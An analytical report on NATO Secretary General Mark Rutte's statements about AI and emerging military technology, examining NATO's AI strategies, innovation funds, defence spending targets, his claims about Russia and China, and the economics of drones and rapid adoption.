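# Mark Rutte on AI and emerging technology as NATO Secretary General

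## Rutte's office and NATO's existing AI policy

Mark Rutte, prime minister of the Netherlands for 14 years, became Secretary General of NATO on 1 October 2024. NATO is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America, known as Allies, and the Secretary General is its top civilian official. Since then, Rutte has made three main claims about artificial intelligence and other new military technology. On 12 December 2024, in *To Prevent War, NATO Must Spend More* (2024), a speech hosted in Brussels by the think tank Carnegie Europe, he warned that NATO risks falling behind Russia and China. On 23 January 2025, in a session at the World Economic Forum in Davos that NATO (2025) transcribed, he argued that "speed is of the essence, not perfection". On 7 December 2026, he told reporters that NATO takes the threat AI poses to its encryption very seriously, and insisted that humans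 must stay in control. Henriques (2026), in *NATO leva "muito a sério" a ameaça que a IA representa*, covered the encryption remarks for a Portuguese newspaper. Onalert's *Ρούτε* (2026), a Greek report from the same day, reported the need for control alongside the need to keep a technological lead.

Rutte seldom makes AI his main subject. On his first day, he named three priorities, according to the trade magazine European Security & Defence: keeping NATO's defences strong, supporting Ukraine and bringing it closer to NATO, and strengthening partnerships. Technology was not among them. He usually discusses it for a few sentences in a speech, as another reason for Allies to spend and produce more.

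### What a Secretary General can do

Rutte led four multiparty Dutch governments and became known for holding coalitions together. The Associated Press article *Mark Rutte is named NATO chief* presents this as good training for leading an alliance that runs on consensus. The Netherlands hosted the first international summit on responsible military AI in 2023, while he was prime minister.

NATO's Secretary General chairs the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments take NATO's political decisions, along with other senior committees. He is also NATO's principal spokesperson and the head of the International Staff, the civil servants at headquarters. As chair he can propose items for discussion, mediate in disputes and deal directly with heads of government and ministers, but only the member governments can make decisions.

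The Allies decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if every one of them can accept it. Michel (2024), in a memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, writes that the Secretary General, the International Staff or any single Ally may start a proposal, though in practice the staff plays the leading role. Before anyone formally submits a text, officials sound out the governments in dozens of committees, in meetings between national missions and in capitals, looking for objections and trying out compromises. Michel concedes that the consensus rule slows some decisions but sees no realistic alternative.

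This gives Rutte a good deal of influence over what NATO members discuss and how proposals are worded. He cannot buy drones, order an army to use an AI system or regulate AI companies. Those powers lie mostly with national governments.

The spending target that Allies adopted in 2025 shows that a Secretary General can win agreement to a proposal but cannot enforce it. According to OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, the Secretary General proposed the target and the Council approved it, as a compromise between American pressure, what European governments could afford and what NATO's defence plans required. Spain then maintained that it could provide its share of forces on 2.1% of GDP. At a press conference on 23 June 2025, reported by the defence publisher Janes, Rutte answered that NATO was "absolutely convinced" Spain would need 3.5%. To hold Spain to that figure, he could only point to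 regular reporting by each country and to a review in 2029, two years after the next election that the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, planned to fight.

The same dependence on governments shapes what Rutte says in public. He speaks on behalf of all the members, "reflecting their common positions", as NATO puts it. The Dutch government's *What does the Secretary General of NATO do* lists neutrality among his tasks. A Secretary General who went far beyond what the governments had agreed would also find it harder to broker their next agreement. So Rutte's statements on technology are usually close to positions that the 32 governments have already accepted or are about to accept.

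Rutte's call for speed at Davos, for example, supported a policy that was already under way. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* shows that work on a plan to get existing technology into use by armed forces faster began in July 2024, before he took office. Leaders endorsed the result in June 2025 as the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which sets a maximum of 24 months for bringing new products into service.

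### The AI strategies he inherited

NATO's AI policy is three years older than Rutte's term. Defence ministers endorsed the first AI strategy in October 2021. In it NATO set four aims: to encourage responsible use by example, to speed up adoption, to protect Allied AI and the ability to innovate, and to guard against malicious use by others. At the centre of the strategy are six Principles of Responsible Use, which Allies promised to follow at every stage of an AI system's life:

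- Lawfulness. Allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law where these apply.
- Responsibility and accountability. People use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a human being is clearly responsible, so that someone can answer for the outcome.
- Explainability and traceability. Systems are "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or national authorities have ways to verify and validate them.
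- Reliability. Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and robustness within those uses. Software that passed its tests for sorting satellite images, for instance, would need new tests before anyone used it to steer a drone.
- Governability. Systems work as intended and allow "appropriate human-machine interaction". Operators can detect unintended consequences, and can disengage a system or switch it off if it misbehaves.
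- Bias mitigation. Developers take active steps to minimise unintended bias in AI systems and in the data behind them.

The principles cover all types of AI application, from office software to weapons. Allies described them as a baseline and said they do not replace existing national or international obligations. The wording leaves governments room for interpretation. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in three of the six principles without a definition, and none of them requires a person to approve each attack. A government that wants a human decision before every strike and one that only requires the ability to switch a system off could both accept the principles, which may partly explain why NATO reached consensus.

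In October 2022 ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Its members come from Allied governments, universities, companies and civil society. They began work on a certification standard for responsible AI at the board's first meeting in February 2023.

Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024, less than three months before Rutte arrived. The main reason for the revision was that generative AI systems, which produce text, computer code, images and audio, had become powerful and widely available. In the revision, NATO called it "vital" to use them, where applicable, "as soon as possible". Allies kept the six principles, barely changed the four aims and increased the number of intended outcomes from six to nine. One outcome is measurable steps to build AI into national forces through NATO's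 defence planning process, which assigns each Ally targets for the forces it should provide. Another is a shared system for testing and validating AI across the member countries.

Allies also acknowledged in the same document that the newest systems raise significant safety concerns, "particularly for military use". They listed accountability, when people and machines work as a team, among the issues that needed NATO's attention. NATO had therefore already put both urgency and caution in writing when Rutte took over.

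Neither text has changed since. NATO's overview of technology policy, updated on 30 November 2026, still presents the 2021 and 2024 strategies as current, and its timeline lists no later AI strategy. Allies endorsed a strategy on communication networks in June 2026 and approved a roadmap for quantum technology in July. An official quoted in UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable* said only that the integration of AI into NATO's own systems was progressing "case by case".

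The political emphasis has shifted slightly. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, of July 2026, says that the leaders are "adopting powerful AI models", but it says nothing else about AI and sets no new rules for it. Principles from 2021 and guidance from July 2024 therefore still govern the models that Allies are adopting now.

### DIANA and the Innovation Fund

When Rutte wants to show that NATO itself does something for new technology, he can point to two bodies, both of which predate him.

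NATO leaders agreed in 2021 to launch DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, which supports start-ups. According to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)*, it runs competitions in which companies answer a defence problem with technology that has both civilian and military uses. Winners receive grants without giving up any ownership, as well as mentors, contact with military users, and access to over 180 test centres and more than 20 accelerator sites, which offer training and advice. AI is one of DIANA's nine fields of interest. For its first cohort, in 2023, DIANA chose 44 companies from over 1,300 applicants. NATO (2026) has since described a Rapid Adoption Service that lets armed forces try these companies' products in operational settings before deciding to buy in quantity.

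The NATO Innovation Fund is a venture capital fund to which 24 Allies committed EUR 1 billion, to be invested over 15 years. The eight Allies that stayed out include the United States, Canada and France. Davies reported in *NATO summit* (Euronews, June 2025) that the fund's staff had looked at more than 2,000 start-ups and invested in 12. Two of those were the Portuguese drone company Tekever and the German firm ARX Robotics, whose products Ukraine uses. The fund gives priority to companies that have come through DIANA but is not required to finance them. Its leaders met the North Atlantic Council on 4 November 2026 and, according to NATO (2026), discussed how to strengthen defence innovation further.

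These instruments are modest. The fund's EUR 1 billion over 15 years averages about EUR 67 million a year. That is roughly 0.01% of what European Allies and Canada together spent on defence in 2025, which was more than USD 571 billion according to NATO.

Neither DIANA nor the Innovation Fund equips an army. In July 2026 NATO leaders agreed an Innovation Scale-Up Package to help newer suppliers move into mass production, but it still left the contracts to Allies (NATO, 2026). The package includes a register of factories with capacity to lease, but NATO is not a party to the deals companies make through it. A start-up could win a DIANA grant, take money from the Innovation Fund, rent a production line from the register and still never sell anything to a defence ministry.

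### The 5% commitment

Most of Rutte's remarks on technology are part of his argument about defence spending. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, Allies committed to investing 5% of GDP a year in defence by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP is for core defence, which covers the armed forces and the targets that NATO's planners assign to each country. Up to 1.5% is for wider security spending, which includes protecting infrastructure and networks, preparing civilians for a crisis, and strengthening the defence industry. The summit declaration includes the phrase "unleash innovation" in this smaller part. Governments submit annual plans for reaching the 3.5%, and Allies will review the whole arrangement in 2029.

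European Allies and Canada are still far from the new defence spending target, which replaced the old guideline of 2% of GDP. Their defence spending rose from 1.4% of their combined GDP in 2014 to 2.3% in 2025, and the amount they spent grew by nearly 20% in 2025 alone.

AI spending can count towards either part of the 5% target. NATO's definition of core defence expenditure includes military research and development and equipment for the armed forces, whether or not that equipment uses AI. Support for start-ups fits more naturally in the 1.5%. Neither part reserves a share for AI, so a government's progress towards 5% does not show how much AI its forces are getting.

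Rutte's own speeches also mix AI with defence spending and production. The title of his Carnegie Europe address includes the demand for spending. At Davos in 2025, he made the remark about speed after complaining that European members spent about 2% on average and that their defence industry was not producing enough. At Davos in January 2026, according to the summary by NATO (2026), he again urged European governments to keep investing more and companies to raise production and innovation "in areas like AI and drones". In context, he is a politician asking for bigger budgets and more production, and AI is one of the things he wants them to deliver, though his sentences on AI make him sound like a technologist when quoted alone.

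### Speeches, answers and press reports

Rutte's prepared speeches are the best evidence of his considered positions, since he and his staff had time to weigh the phrasing against what member governments would accept. NATO marks its transcript of the Carnegie Europe address "As delivered", so the wording is reliable.

The 2025 Davos remarks are also in a NATO transcript, but Rutte made them in a live session. They show what he chose to stress without a drafted text, so a rough comparison he made on the spot should not be treated as a measurement.

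The remarks of December 2026 need the most care because press accounts often report them at second hand. Anadolu Ajansı's *NATO Genel Sekreteri Rutte*, for instance, is a Turkish agency's version of what the Financial Times reported that he had told journalists. The accounts agree on the day and on the threat to encryption, so readers can rely on those points. The exact wording is less reliable after passing through a reporter and a translator, and the meaning of "control" depends heavily on the sentence around it. Where any remark seems to go beyond a text that all the Allies have endorsed, such as the AI strategy, the endorsed text is NATO's policy.

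## The warning that NATO is falling behind Russia and China

Rutte gave the warning most fully at Carnegie Europe on 12 December 2024, ten weeks into the job. He said that no Ally faced an imminent military threat and that NATO's deterrence was good "for now", but he worried about the situation four to five years ahead.

Rutte's argument starts with Russia, which has put its economy on a war footing. He expected it to spend 7 to 8% of GDP on its military in 2025, about a third of the state budget. Russian factories make up for lower quality with quantity, helped by China, Iran and North Korea, and Russia is rebuilding its forces faster than NATO had expected. Decades of low investment and narrow national interests have left Europe's defence industry "too small, too fragmented and too slow". China is acquiring advanced weapons faster than the United States, expanding its nuclear arsenal and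 investing massively in "AI, quantum and space", which will help it "with planning, command and control, and targeting". Rutte concluded that "Russia and China are racing ahead" and that NATO risked "lagging behind", but said it could "outpace our competitors" if it boosted its industry.

That is the only time he named AI in the speech. He mentioned it once more in his answers, saying that Allies would need both heavy equipment and the latest technology, "including what we can learn from AI". NATO's (2024) summary covers only spending and production.

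Rutte's warning is mostly about output. Everything he said about Russia's lead concerned the volume and speed of production. He spoke of AI investment by China but not by Russia, and he said that China was "challenging our technological edge", which assumes that NATO still has one. The warning's best-known line, "racing ahead", treats Russia's lead in quantity and China's challenge in technology as if they were the same problem, and so suggests a wider technological gap than Rutte described.

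### Five to six times faster

Rutte attributed the "five to six times faster than the US" claim about Chinese weapons to "some sources", which he did not name. The claim most likely comes from Major General Cameron Holt, then head of contracting for the US Air Force, who told a 2022 conference that China was "about five to six times faster than us in acquisition". Holt introduced the number with the word "anecdotally", according to the Acquisition Talk blog post *China's weapons acquisition cycle 5-6x faster than the United States* (2022).

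The caveat soon disappeared. Jones (2023) attributed the same ratio to "some U.S. government estimates" in *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base Is Not Prepared for a Possible Conflict*. Jones and Palmer (2024) did the same in *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Their wording is so close to Rutte's that he or a speechwriter probably took the claim from them.

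Holt was complaining about American budgeting, not presenting a measurement of Chinese industry. The War Zone's *China Acquiring New Weapons Five Times Faster Than U.S. Warns Top Official* reports his objections that US law ties money to a named programme and a phase within it, and that officials must decide about four years ahead which technologies to fund. He also said that China spends one dollar for every twenty the US spends to get the same capability. That cannot be true in general. *Estimating China’s Defense Spending* (2024) puts Chinese defence spending at $471 billion in 2024, about 36% of the comparable US amount. At twenty to one, that budget would buy roughly seven times as much capability as America's, and China's armed forces are far less capable than that.

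Jones and Palmer give a more useful figure later in their report. According to one US defence official, China takes less than seven years on average to deliver a new capability and the United States takes 16. That makes China about 2.3 times faster, which is still a serious gap but less than half the one Rutte cited.

Neither ratio shows who has more. Jones and Palmer's comparison of the two forces, from March 2024, is mixed:

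| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main battle tanks | 4,700 | 2,640 |
| Artillery systems | 9,722 | 6,443 |
| Surface warships, corvettes and larger | 151 | 122 |
| Combined displacement of those ships (tons) | 781,850 | 2,026,499 |
| Vertical missile launch cells, ships and submarines | 4,296 | 9,922 |
| Nuclear attack submarines | 6 | 52 |
| Fifth-generation combat aircraft | 200 | 816 |

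China had more tanks, guns and ships, while the United States had far more of the expensive equipment. Jones and Palmer think the gap is closing. They estimate China's shipbuilding capacity at roughly 230 times America's, and note that China could concentrate its forces near its own coast while the United States has commitments around the world.

### Three months against a year

Rutte also said that Russia produces in three months what NATO produces in a year. At Carnegie Europe, he attributed this to "some numbers" and did not limit the claim to any type of weapon. At Chatham House, a London think tank, he limited it to ammunition in June 2025, according to NATO's transcript.

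Rutte's claim that Russia produces four times as much as NATO is plausible only for ammunition. In Berlin in December 2025, according to NATO's transcript, he said that Russia's $200 billion defence budget buys about as much as European NATO members get for all their defence spending. The United States spends more than all of those members together, so Russia could hardly be making four times as many weapons of every kind as the whole alliance. Even for ammunition, Rutte named no source and did not say whether he meant only artillery shells.

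At Chatham House, Rutte cited the ammunition figure along with the size of the two economies, $50 trillion for NATO and $2 trillion for Russia. If Russia makes four times as much ammunition as NATO with an economy one twenty-fifth the size, it makes 100 times as much per dollar of GDP.

Whether a hundredfold gap is possible depends on three things, which multiply together:

ammunition per dollar of GDP = (share of GDP spent on defence) × (share of defence spending that goes on ammunition) × (ammunition bought per dollar)

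Russia spends 7 to 8% of its GDP on defence, compared with 2.3% for European Allies and Canada and around 3.5% for the United States, a difference of two to three times. Prices add a difference of about the same size. If $200 billion in Russia buys what costs European members more than $500 billion, a dollar buys two and a half to three times as much there. Multiplied together, these differences make a gap of five to nine times.

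The rest, a factor of 11 to 20, would have to come from a difference in the share of its defence budget each side spends on ammunition. If NATO members spent 1%, Russia would have to spend between 11 and 20%. That is high but conceivable for a country that is firing shells every day in a land war, especially if its shells are simpler and cheaper than NATO's. The Allies' budgets also have to cover aircraft carriers, fighter jets and nuclear submarines.

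So the gap could exist for one cheap product that Russia urgently needs and that NATO members had bought sparingly for decades. Russian factories are not a hundred times more productive than NATO's, and no technological lead could make them so. Most of the gap comes from what governments chose to buy. Rutte blamed bureaucracy and companies that wait for ten-year contracts, and both can slow the response to a shortage.

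A member of the Chatham House audience pointed out that ammunition Russia fires in Ukraine cannot be used against NATO. Rutte agreed that the danger would grow once a ceasefire allowed Russia to build up stocks. He added that its stockpiles might already be growing slightly, though he called that "debatable".

### How the warning changed during 2025

Rutte's claim about ammunition changed during the year. In late July, according to The Washington Times (2025), he gave a much higher figure, saying that Russia was making three times as much in three months as NATO made in a year. That would be a ratio of twelve to one, and it may be a slip by Rutte or the newspaper. On 6 November, at an industry forum in Bucharest transcribed by NATO (2025), he said that Russia had been producing more ammunition than all the Allies together "until recently", but "not anymore". Chomsky pointed out in *NATO now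 producing more ammunition than Russia, says Secretary General Mark Rutte* that Rutte gave no figures and did not specify the types of ammunition.

By Rutte's own account, the four-to-one ratio he used in June no longer holds. If his June and November claims were both accurate and counted the same things, NATO's output more than quadrupled relative to Russia's in five months, which is hard to believe. In Berlin, he said that European production of 155 mm shells, the standard NATO artillery calibre, had risen sixfold in two years, which at a steady pace is about 45% every five months. The ratio was therefore probably already out of date in June, unless he was counting something different in November.

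Rutte's emphasis on AI varied with his audience. He did not mention it in his prepared speech at Chatham House. In his answers to questions, he imagined a general conceding "yes, drones and AI, et cetera", but telling him that every war starts with stockpiles of ammunition. At NATO's Cloud Conference on 24 November, he emphasized technology, warning that adversaries were advancing in AI and quantum computing and that Allies must adopt cloud services faster "or we will fall behind", according to NATO. His prepared speech in Berlin the following month did not mention AI.

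Rutte also changed how he described China. At Carnegie Europe, he had presented it as a technological competitor in its own right. In Berlin he called it "Russia's lifeline" and said that about 80% of the critical electronic components in Russian drones and other systems were made there. He now cited ammunition as an area of progress and gave new figures for Russian output: some 2,900 attack drones a month and around 2,000 cruise and ballistic missiles in 2025. In December 2024 he had said the danger was four to five years away, and a year later he still said Russia could be ready to use force against NATO "within five years".

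### Whether NATO is behind in AI

There is a good case that NATO is not falling behind Russia and China. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models come from American companies. The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. Confident predictions of defeat now look wrong. The War Zone recalls that Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times on leaving his post that the contest with China in AI, machine learning and cyber capabilities was "already over".

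The United States also keeps an advantage in some advanced weapons, particularly undersea, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo*. Rutte told the Carnegie audience that the Allies have half the world's economic and military might. Some critics attribute the campaign for more arms production to lobbying by defence companies, a view that Jones and Palmer report but do not share. A general claim that NATO is lagging in AI is therefore wrong.

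But a country can have the best models and still be slow to give them to its soldiers. Jones and Palmer describe a Chinese concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which a network of sensors and communications uses AI to help find weaknesses in US forces and quickly coordinate fire against them. This closely matches what Rutte said about planning, command and control, and targeting. The concept is evidence of what China's military wants to do, but it doesn't show whether its units can do it in combat, and Rutte has offered no evidence on that.

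China may not need to lead in research to benefit from AI. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) found that China's military puts most of its technical effort into absorbing inventions from elsewhere, through reverse engineering, purchases, theft and close ties with civilian industry. If a Chinese model were six months behind the best American one, but China's army got it into service in a year, a NATO army that took the full 24 months allowed by the Rapid Adoption Action Plan would be using technology about six months older than China's.

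The case is weaker for Russia. As evidence, Rutte cites its shells, tanks, missiles and drones, many of which depend on Chinese electronics. He grouped Russia with China, North Korea and Iran at the Cloud Conference, but he did not show in any of these speeches that Russian forces use AI better than NATO's do.

### Whether a stronger NATO makes its rivals more nervous

At Carnegie Europe, the moderator read out a question from the online audience asking whether strengthening NATO could cause more instability by making countries outside it more nervous. "No, it's not conceivable," Rutte answered. He said that NATO is a defensive organisation based on democracy and the rule of law, and that the real danger is that Putin might attack if he thought the Allies could not defend themselves.

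The question describes what political scientists call the security dilemma. One country arms to protect itself. Its rival cannot be sure of its intentions and sees that many of the new weapons could also be used to attack, so it arms in response, and both may end up less safe. This can happen even when neither side plans to attack, so it is not enough to answer that NATO is defensive, because how Russia and China respond depends on what they believe.

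Rutte's later remarks make the nervousness easy to imagine. At Chatham House he called for a "more lethal" NATO with more long-range missiles, while insisting it would stay defensive. In Berlin he said Putin believes "that we want to destroy Russia". He called this view distorted, but a leader who holds it could still see a NATO build-up as preparation for an attack. Rutte also finds China's build-up threatening, partly because China arms "without any transparency". Chinese officials could make a similar complaint about NATO's military AI, which is much harder for outsiders to count than ships or tanks.

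There is a stronger argument for arming than the one Rutte gave. Russia attacked Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, and neither was a member of NATO. If Putin is driven more by ambition than by fear, weakness would tempt him and restraint by NATO would do little to calm him. This suggests that arming is the smaller risk, though it could still be dangerous.

### Invention, adoption or production

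Rutte's warning that NATO risks lagging behind is better supported in some areas than in others. The evidence of a gap is weakest for invention, because the United States leads in AI models.

There is more evidence of a gap in production. Jones describes nearly two dozen runs of a war game about Taiwan. In every run, the United States used up its Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles within the first week. Each missile takes nearly two years to produce, and the 2023 US budget proposed buying only 88. Higher spending increases supplies only slowly. European Allies and Canada spent an extra $139 billion on defence in 2025, according to NATO, but Rutte told Chatham House that a Patriot air defence system ordered that day would take ten years to arrive, though he admitted he was exaggerating slightly.

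Others think the main problem is adoption. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) argues that the United States is "losing the ability to field that edge at scale, at speed", because its procurement system suits careful peacetime testing and not the rapid changes of war. Holt's complaint about budgeting and the comparison of seven years with 16 are similar.

Rutte's call to "boost our industry" makes sense for a shortage of shells or missiles, but it is a poor response to the Chinese use of AI he described in the same speech. Once an army has approved software, it can copy it at almost no cost, so new factories would do little to speed up adoption, except where the software needs drones or data centres to run on. The delay comes earlier, while officials test the software, write the contract, connect it to secure networks and train people to use it.

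## The call for faster adoption and the lessons from Ukraine

Rutte discussed the problem of slow adoption at Davos on 23 January 2025, six weeks after the Carnegie address. It was his fullest statement on technology, and in it he put drones ahead of AI. According to NATO's transcript, the moderator asked which change would most affect the balance of power "as you see AI coming". Rutte answered that it was drones. He said Ukrainians were using $400 drones to destroy Russian tanks worth millions, and added that AI would "also be transformative".

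He then complained that NATO insists on perfection. On a scale of one to ten, Ukraine settles for a six or a seven, while NATO brings out only nines and tens. "We don't have that luxury anymore," he said. He still wanted "enough quality", but he did not explain what the scores measure, so a six could be a drone that works well but only in daylight, or one that often crashes.

Later in the session he blamed bureaucracy for the slow adoption of AI. He said defence ministries are used to buying huge tanks, fighter jets and ships, and find it hard to work with the start-ups that make the newest technology. He was more positive about Baltic Sentry, a NATO operation that uses sea drones alongside ships and aircraft to protect undersea cables. He said Ukraine leads in new technology because it has to introduce some every two weeks, and the Russians copy it within two weeks.

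That is at the fast end of what others report. Army Technology reports that better countermeasures can make even the best drones useless in "a few weeks". Goussac and Boulanin (2026) write in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report, that an advantage from AI can disappear within months. By any of these estimates, an enemy will have adapted many times before a weapon that takes ten years to buy is delivered.

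### Whether innovation saves money

Rutte also argued at Davos that without faster innovation, Allies would "have to spend even more". He had earlier said at Carnegie Europe that Allies would need to spend at least 4% of GDP if they spent more without spending better, and that innovation and joint purchasing would lower that figure.

Six months later, Allies agreed to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence, which gives a rough idea of the saving he needed. If the same forces would otherwise cost 4%, each dollar has to buy about 14% more (4 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.14). It is not absurd to hope for this, since large joint orders can lower prices without any new technology. But 4% was his minimum, and if the forces would otherwise cost more than that, the gain would have to be larger.

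New technology saves money only if it replaces something more expensive. Rutte's view that armies also need heavy systems is sensible military advice, but it weakens his argument about cost. An army that buys drones and keeps all its tanks spends more and has to supply both. Cheap drones have already created a large new expense for NATO. At Ankara in July 2026, Allies agreed to invest more than $40 billion over five years in defences against drones.

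### What a $400 drone achieves

The drones Rutte had in mind are mostly first-person view (FPV) drones. The operator wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and flies it into the target, where it explodes. His example assumes that one drone destroys one tank. The real cost depends on how many drones miss and how many hits a target needs:

drone cost per destroyed target = cost per flight × hits needed ÷ share of flights that hit

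In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, reports statistics he kept during six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. Each flight cost about $500 in materials. Of these flights, 43% hit the intended target and exploded, and enemy jamming brought down 31%. The success rate fell to between 20 and 30% when he included missions that the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference.

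Axe cites the journalist David Hambling, who calculated from one month's figures for a Ukrainian drone brigade that it took seven flights on average to destroy a target of any kind.

The last row of the table gives a deliberately pessimistic estimate based on national figures. Ukraine built close to three million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* reports that the defence minister counted 819,737 successful strikes that year, which knocked out or severely damaged more than 29,000 heavy weapons such as tanks and artillery. The estimate assumes that every drone built was used against those heavy weapons, although drones also hit other targets.

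| Assumption | Drone flights per target | Cost of drones |
|---|---|---|
| Rutte's example: every drone destroys a tank | 1 | $400 |
| Jajcay's hit rate, if one hit is enough | 2.3 | about $1,200 |
| Hambling's average for all targets | 7 | $3,500 |
| All FPV drones built in 2025, heavy weapons only | 103 | about $52,000 |

None of these rates is for tanks alone, which are harder to destroy than most targets. The Ukrainian count may also be too high. Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) links it to a system that awards units points for hits confirmed on video, and several units could hit the same vehicle. Even if only half of the 29,000 were real losses, the pessimistic figure would rise to about $103,000, or 5% of the price of a $2 million tank. Rutte's example exaggerates how cheaply a drone can destroy a tank, but he is right that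 the cost comparison heavily favours the drone.

A general deciding what to buy needs to know whether another weapon would destroy the same tank more cheaply or reliably, not how the drone's price compares with the tank's. Most of Jajcay's missions were against targets that another weapon, often a mortar, had already hit, and he never struck anything beyond the range of artillery. A mortar shell costs less than $100, and a good crew can land one in under five minutes, compared with about 15 for his drones. Mortars also have the advantage of being able to fire in fog or at night. Jajcay gives no hit rate for mortars, however, so their lower price per shot does not prove a lower price per destroyed vehicle.

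Jajcay left the front before drones guided by fibre-optic cable became common. Jamming cannot stop them, but they cost about twice as much, and Army Technology cites reports that they miss as much as 80% of the time. At $1,000 a flight and a 20% hit rate, a hit would cost $5,000.

### Whether Ukraine's methods suit NATO

Justin Bronk, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, is the most prominent sceptic. In RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, he argues that Ukraine relies too heavily on drones, that this is causing it serious problems, and that Western armies should not copy it. He explains in RUSI's *Why Drones Can’t Replace Traditional Firepower* (2025) that Ukraine does this "out of necessity". Goussac and Boulanin likewise trace the demand for cheap drones to Ukraine's shortage of tanks and artillery.

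Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drones buzz on* (2025) cites Bronk's view that good anti-tank missiles and artillery stop vehicles and massed infantry far more reliably than FPV drones. It also reports that Ukraine's most urgent requests to its allies are for long-range weapons. According to Defense News' *NATO beware* (2025), Bronk thinks NATO would be making a mistake if it relied on masses of small drones instead of traditional weapons to deter Russia.

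NATO also has a large modern air force, which Ukraine lacks. If its aircraft can reach a Russian armoured column, NATO has less need to hunt the vehicles one at a time. Russia would probably fight differently too. Forces News' *Ukraine can’t concentrate forces due Russia’s developed precision warfare strategy, expert says* describes a RUSI report predicting that Russia would open a war against NATO with expensive missiles aimed at vital targets, because its analysts think the first phase decides the outcome. An army that had trained and equipped itself mainly against cheap drones would be badly prepared for such an attack.

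Others are closer to Rutte. A report by Robert Tollast, covered in The National's *West poorly equipped for future drone wars* (2025), warns that Britain and NATO risk entering a major war with "a critical shortage of drones, drone components, and raw materials". He wants governments to treat drones like ammunition or fuel. Later events have lent support to this view. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) finds that Ukraine's drone programmes have begun to outperform Russia's at every level, with results at the front and in the skies above Russia. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a speaker agrees that better use of drones has helped, but gives more of the credit to Ukraine's success in combining them with infantry and artillery.

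The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. Bronk objects to replacing heavy weapons with drones, and Rutte wants both. They would disagree about how to spend additional money. Bronk's case is strong for the opening weeks of a war, when NATO would still have its best missiles. It is weaker for a long war, because NATO could use up those missiles faster than factories can replace them, and would then need cheap weapons it could make in large numbers.

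A large stockpile of FPV drones would be a poor investment. If a design lasts only weeks against a competent enemy, most of the stock would be obsolete before anyone used it. The more useful lesson from Ukraine is how to change a product quickly once it is in service, and this applies to NATO whether it is buying drones, missiles or software. Ukraine has built institutions for this, such as Brave1, a state programme that started in 2023. Through Brave1, developers can test new equipment with the military, and units can buy directly from an online catalogue of over 1,000 products.

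### From Davos to Ankara

Allied leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan on 25 June 2025, five months after Davos. A NATO official told Euronews (2025) that the alliance was in "a tech race". The 24-month limit in NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) is flexible. Allies aim to meet it "in general", and a footnote allows the time to vary with the product and its maturity. The period runs from when a government identifies a need to when its forces have bought and integrated the product.

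Market research should take about three of the 24 months. Once officials have found a possible solution, testing and integration should take about 12. That leaves about nine months for everything else, including the contract. NATO can help with shared test ranges, training for procurement officials and "Innovation Badges" for products that have passed tests, but governments are responsible for carrying out the plan.

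NATO's 24-month limit is fast by the standards of defence procurement. Britain's 2024 reform, as Goussac and Boulanin describe it, allows up to five years for equipment and three for digital programmes. The reform also included a warning against waiting for a "100% solution" that may arrive too late, an argument Rutte later made. The NATO plan is slow by Ukrainian standards, since 24 months is 52 of Rutte's two-week cycles. The limit also covers only the first delivery, but a product will be useful only if the manufacturer can keep changing it afterwards.

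At the Cloud Conference in November 2025, Rutte applied the argument to computing. Cloud services let armed forces store data and run software on shared remote servers, and much military AI will need them. NATO (2025) reports that he pointed to Ukraine's rapid move to the cloud, which limited the damage from Russian attacks. He also addressed governments' worries about losing control of their data and called for balancing national control with shared capabilities. Ukraine's move to the cloud is a better example than the $400 drone for an alliance in peacetime, because Allies can copy it without fighting Ukraine's kind of war.

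His appeals to industry in 2026 focused more on production. After an Industry Day in January, he told a transatlantic industry forum on 10 June that companies needed to speed up production and innovation, according to NATO. He addressed the forum again in Rome on 12 November, and NATO's headline for that speech was about expanding transatlantic defence cooperation.

The Ankara summit of 7 and 8 July came between the two. According to NATO, Rutte said there that the focus had "shifted decisively from setting targets to delivering results". Allies announced more than 50 billion in new purchases (euros according to NATO (2026), dollars according to the leaders' declaration). They also launched the Drone Edge programme, which includes the $40 billion for defences against drones. NATO's leaders say in the declaration that they are developing a shared "warfighting cloud", but they do not mention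 the 24-month limit.

Parts of the plan are now in place. By July 2026, according to the Innovation Scale-Up Package published at the summit, pilots were under way for the test ranges and for a catalogue of new products that could meet NATO's force targets. Allies had also completed a first round of Task Force X in the Baltic, which puts new technology into service alongside conventional forces. At Ankara, NATO opened a single contact point for companies and published its first list of areas where it wants innovation. The list covers large land formations, air and missile defence, deep strike, medical evacuation and logistics. AI is not listed separately, though it could help in all of these areas. On 5 November, NATO launched a marketplace to speed up purchases of counter-drone equipment (NATO, 2026), about 18 months after Ukraine opened its Brave1 marketplace.

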